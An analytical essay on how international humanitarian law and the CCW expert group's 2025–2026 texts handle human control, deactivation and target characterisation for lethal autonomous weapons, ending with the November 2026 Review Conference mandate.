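### The states outside the Protocol

Most states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran, Türkiye, Singapore and Sri Lanka are not, and several of these matter for autonomous weapons. Article 57 does not bind them as treaty law, but they are still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as legally required.

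The ICRC's study of customary law includes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack in these circumstances. This wording arguably supports the wider reading, since fitting a radio could be a feasible step. But a state outside the Protocol can dispute the ICRC's account of custom. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September 2026 that it applies the "must" clauses in the GGE's text only as far as its existing obligations go, and that accepting them did not mean recognising them as custom.

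Agreed rules for autonomous weapons could therefore add the most for states outside the Protocol, but several of those states have been among the most reluctant to accept new rules.

### The rolling text of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS had a fairly complete draft by 18 December 2025. The draft characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons, combined with other technology, that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. A weapon still counts if a person sets its target parameters or uses it only to damage objects. Because the test is what the weapon can do, a drone that attacks by itself would presumably count even if a supervisor could stop it. The Dutch advisers' definition excluded such a drone.

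The draft banned using these weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways for states to ensure it. People within a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations. A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. States should limit its targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

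The phrase "context-appropriate" leaves a lot open. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the campaign group Article 36 argued in 2025 that the draft spelled out what the phrase should include rather than turning it into a blanket obligation. That defence depends on the strength of the listed measures, and the measure on deactivation is one of the weakest.

A timer alone would satisfy that measure, because it calls for timely deactivation "and/or" an automatic stop. The drone that searches for two hours could comply by blowing itself up at the end, even though nobody could have stopped any of its attacks before then. On the wider reading of Article 57, a state that followed the measure might still breach the treaty if its commander left out a radio that was feasible to include.

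Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require every autonomous weapon to have both a receiver and a way to stop itself. A receiver is useless while the enemy is jamming it, but the weapon could still stop itself. States that want weapons to keep searching through jamming would probably refuse this change. A compromise closer to Article 57 would require timely deactivation wherever a link is feasible and automatic deactivation elsewhere.

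### The argument over a capacity to act

In March 2026 the United States proposed replacing human control with "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), reporting for a women's peace organisation in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. By the start of the final session on 31 August, the GGE's chair had offered a different compromise, under which humans would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that it would comply with IHL.

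Delegates disagreed about the paragraph on 1 September. Norway's delegate thought it implied that a determination before activation is always enough. The delegate said it can be enough, but that constant care under Article 57 requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

Ireland had proposed different wording. People would not need to exercise constant direct control, but they would have to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" "throughout the operation of the system". The UN (2026) used automatic speech recognition to transcribe that afternoon's discussion and does not treat the transcript as an official record, so quotations from it may contain errors. This quotation is fairly reliable because the delegates of Singapore and Finland both read it out in the same words.

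Singapore objected that the wording seemed to impose constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully while the system operates if threats arrive within seconds. Singapore is clearly right about that situation, which is the same as the earlier example of a ship's gun facing a hypersonic missile.

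Norway replied that Ireland's wording did not require constant control. In its view, if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, the person must be able to apply that judgement to the system at that point. Norway proposed adding that this includes cases "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

On this reading, the rule would not prevent a ship from using its gun. The crew make a judgement when they switch the gun to automatic. If air traffic control then warns them that an airliner will pass in five minutes, they must reconsider, and can switch the gun off or narrow its arc of fire. Nobody has to decide about each missile in the four seconds available. Singapore's example is therefore an argument against requiring a veto over every shot, which Norway did not ask for.

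Norway's version would matter much more for the drone without a link. When the aid agency phones, headquarters has a new judgement to make but no way to act on it. But on the narrow reading of Article 57, the law requires no further judgement once the attack can no longer be cancelled, so Norway's wording would then require nothing of the commander. The capacity Norway's wording requires depends on when the law requires a judgement, so the wording cannot settle the disagreement over Article 57 by itself.

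Finland came closest to the terms of the timing formula. Its delegate said that all weapons have "a point of no return beyond which an attack can no longer be aborted", and that autonomous weapons have one as far as direct human control is concerned, although their own software can still abort the attack at any point. Finland wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system" from Ireland's proposal.

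Article 57 does not name who must cancel an attack, so such software may help attackers comply, as the guest post *Autonomous control is human control* argued. But the software can't take account of a phone call from an aid agency, and it can't easily weigh civilian harm against a military advantage that may have changed since launch. An automatic abort is therefore useful alongside a human one, but it is a poor substitute where a human could feasibly cancel the attack.

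#### Pakistan's distinction

Pakistan explained the difference between the two camps most clearly. Its delegate described care as "a standard of conduct" and capacity as an ability to act. The delegate argued that if giving effect to a judgement means only that people act with care, a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan also worried that the chair's word "provided" could allow a determination made in good faith before the attack to replace control.

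A commander can take care without having the capacity to cancel an attack, for example by studying the roads and consulting lawyers but then launching a drone that has no receiver. A supervisor with a perfect link has that capacity, but takes no care if asleep. Rules that mention only care or only capacity leave civilians exposed to one of these failures. Article 57 expressly requires care, but on its narrow reading it does not require capacity, so a new instrument would have to add that requirement.

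Pakistan is not a party to the Protocol, so it was arguing for a more explicit requirement than its own treaty obligations contain. The United States had proposed that morning that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan did not ask for constant direct control, and its delegate thought the two positions were closer than they looked.

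#### Reservations

Israel had serious concerns about Ireland's wording and wanted the paragraph to address the legal outcome instead of how people reach it. Its delegate argued that people can exercise judgement without supervising a weapon continuously, by designing it, setting its operating limits, planning the mission and deciding to activate the weapon. Israel also objected to the chair's compromise, because it might require a person to make a determination each time a weapon is used.

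An outcome test has some appeal because IHL protects civilians from harm rather than from bad procedure, but people can check the outcome only after the attack. A commander has to decide beforehand, based on what might happen. Singapore made a related point when it asked the group to keep the word "anticipated", because the legal standard is what attackers could expect, not perfect prediction.

Türkiye recorded that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control, and that the clause about mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Autonomous navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection could cover much more. If it allows a drone to fire at an air-defence battery that threatens it, the drone would start an attack on a target that nobody had chosen.

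The United States disputed the word "timely", arguing that IHL sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It suggested measures, where feasible, to deactivate a weapon "when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated", a suggestion it took from the CCW's rules on mines. This would do little for the convoy, because a drone that is still searching for tanks still serves its purpose when civilian trucks drive into its path.

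But the United States also acknowledged Ireland's worry that a long time can pass between people's judgements and a weapon's effects. It proposed a separate measure, again where feasible, "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". This is close to the wider reading of Article 57. The main difference is that the American delegate did not list the ability to intervene as always necessary. The delegate listed three things that are: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm.

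Delegations disagreed about whether every measure on the list is required. Israel, Canada and Australia treated the list as tools that states may choose from. The ICRC replied that every measure is necessary for autonomous weapons, though the details will vary, and that the list sets no particular limit on area or time. The ICRC asked only for control of the weapon's effects, as it had in its position paper. Sri Lanka wanted more, and called "indirect" control a loophole that would let programming before the mission replace supervision during it.

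### What the report of 4 September changed

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. The UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026) lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Two days later, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, reported that the text was not yet public. A search did not turn up the adopted wording, so the comparison below relies on what the chair and delegations said about the drafts and the result.

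| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Evidence from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for an autonomous weapon | It "can" identify, select and engage | It "is capable of" doing so |
| Targets that people chose | No express exclusion | Excluded if people determined a specific target or specific group |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
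| Governing law | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Deactivation | Timely "and/or" automatic | In debate on 1 September; final wording not found |

States disagreed about the change of word order in the description of the human role. Norway feared that putting "control" first, without the word "human" before it, would diminish the human part. Pakistan thought people might read the new wording as allowing a machine to control itself. Israel supported the change because the single phrase "human judgment and control" could suggest ongoing human control of the weapon. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that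 human judgement is the essential part.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the paragraph's deletion, according to a UN transcript of 3 September. He said some delegations refused the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Chile and New Zealand were among the states that regretted the deletion.

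The paragraph numbers also changed between drafts. The clause about mission parameters was 38C in the draft discussed on 1 September and 37D in the revised draft two days later. Türkiye cited it as 36D on the final day. The deleted paragraph explains the first change, and the second suggests that another paragraph was removed or merged with its neighbour during the final night of talks.

It is unclear what happened to Ireland's phrase. On 3 September Pakistan said the paragraph on the human role still needed work, while India thought it was in good shape, according to another UN (2026) transcript. Delegations discussed it in an informal meeting that evening. When in den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, he said the text requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them, according to a UN transcript. He didn't say whether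 people must retain the capacity to act on a judgement after activation.

Supporters of stronger rules accepted the package without much enthusiasm. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone" and expected that it would need improving later. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted negotiations to be based on the agreed elements.

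### "Specific group of targets"

The exclusion for targets that people chose could determine whether any of these measures apply to a weapon. If a missile falls outside the characterisation, the measures on deactivation do not apply to it, no matter how long it flies after it can no longer be recalled. The delegations therefore spent much of the session's first two days discussing where the characterisation's boundary should lie.

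Norway gave the most concrete examples in the UN transcript of 1 September. It understands the characterisation of autonomous weapons to exclude a missile if the operator has chosen one enemy vehicle with a particular number plate, or one group that is together in space and time, such as a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. The operator need not have picked out each tank. But if the operator has named three combatants in different parts of the battlefield, Norway still counts a weapon that searches for them as autonomous.

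A few hours before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch recorded the clarification described earlier, which excludes a weapon from the characterisation if people have themselves determined the group of targets, but not if they have set only a class of targets. A sensor-fuzed shell would thus seem to fall outside the characterisation if fired at a particular column of parked tanks, but inside it if fired to hit any armoured vehicle on a stretch of road.

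He did not repeat Norway's condition that the members of a group must be together, so it is unclear how to treat a list of 40 launchers spread across a province. Each may be a target that people determined, but a drone searching for them one after another must itself find and recognise each one, possibly weeks after the staff drew up the list.

The recorded understanding also contains some tension. In den Bosch said that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. Yet the exclusion depends on what people determined for a given attack. A missile that can search for its own targets might be fired at one particular convoy. It then seems to count as autonomous if judged by its capability, but not if judged by how its crew used it. In den Bosch asked states to read the two sentences together but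 gave no example of this kind.

Some delegations had tried to add timing to the test. Under one version, the exclusion would have applied only if people determined the moment of engagement as well as the target. Israel answered that the essential question is who chooses the target, not when the attack happens. China pointed out that weapons triggered by their targets have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the moment in advance. Singapore added that people can only anticipate the circumstances of an attack, not determine them. The understanding recorded on 4 September mentions the "manner of engagement" but not the moment of engagement.

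Because the characterisation leaves out timing, it would exclude a missile fired at a chosen convoy whether the flight takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The longer flight leaves much more time for civilian vehicles to take the tanks' place, yet none of the agreed measures would require anyone to be able to stop the missile. Article 57 would still apply to the states it binds.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

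The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Anews reported that it gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate.

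Some delegations refused to accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Reports in English also give the agreed verb as "elaborate". A mandate to negotiate would have implied that states meant to finish and adopt rules. The mandate they accepted allows them to spend two years drafting and still end with a political declaration or nothing.

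Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to go further and proposed launching negotiations, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) by the Singaporean news channel CNA. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the UN human rights office had warned beforehand that, unless states prohibited weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could get hold of them. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

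Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye had told the GGE that its work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The United Kingdom and China took positions in between, at least in public. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that could win broad support, and China wanted one that was acceptable to everyone.

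In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of the convention's 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection is enough to block negotiations.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, but she was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules. Critics could reply that the GGE had already spent three years on the elements of an instrument. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the issues left from the final week.

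Those issues include most of what an operator would need to know about cancelling an attack. Judging by press accounts, the conference does not appear to have settled whether people must stay able to stop a weapon after activation, what counts as "timely", or whether a self-destruct timer can replace a radio. The group can take up all of these questions before 2028, but any answer will again need the consent of states that consider existing law sufficient.

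States that lose patience could move the talks elsewhere. In October, 163 countries supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, in a committee of the UN General Assembly. At least 35 of them are outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. The General Assembly can start treaty talks by majority vote, which would remove the veto that held back the conference in Geneva. But Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and a treaty written over the objections of Russia and the United States would not bind either country unless it joined.
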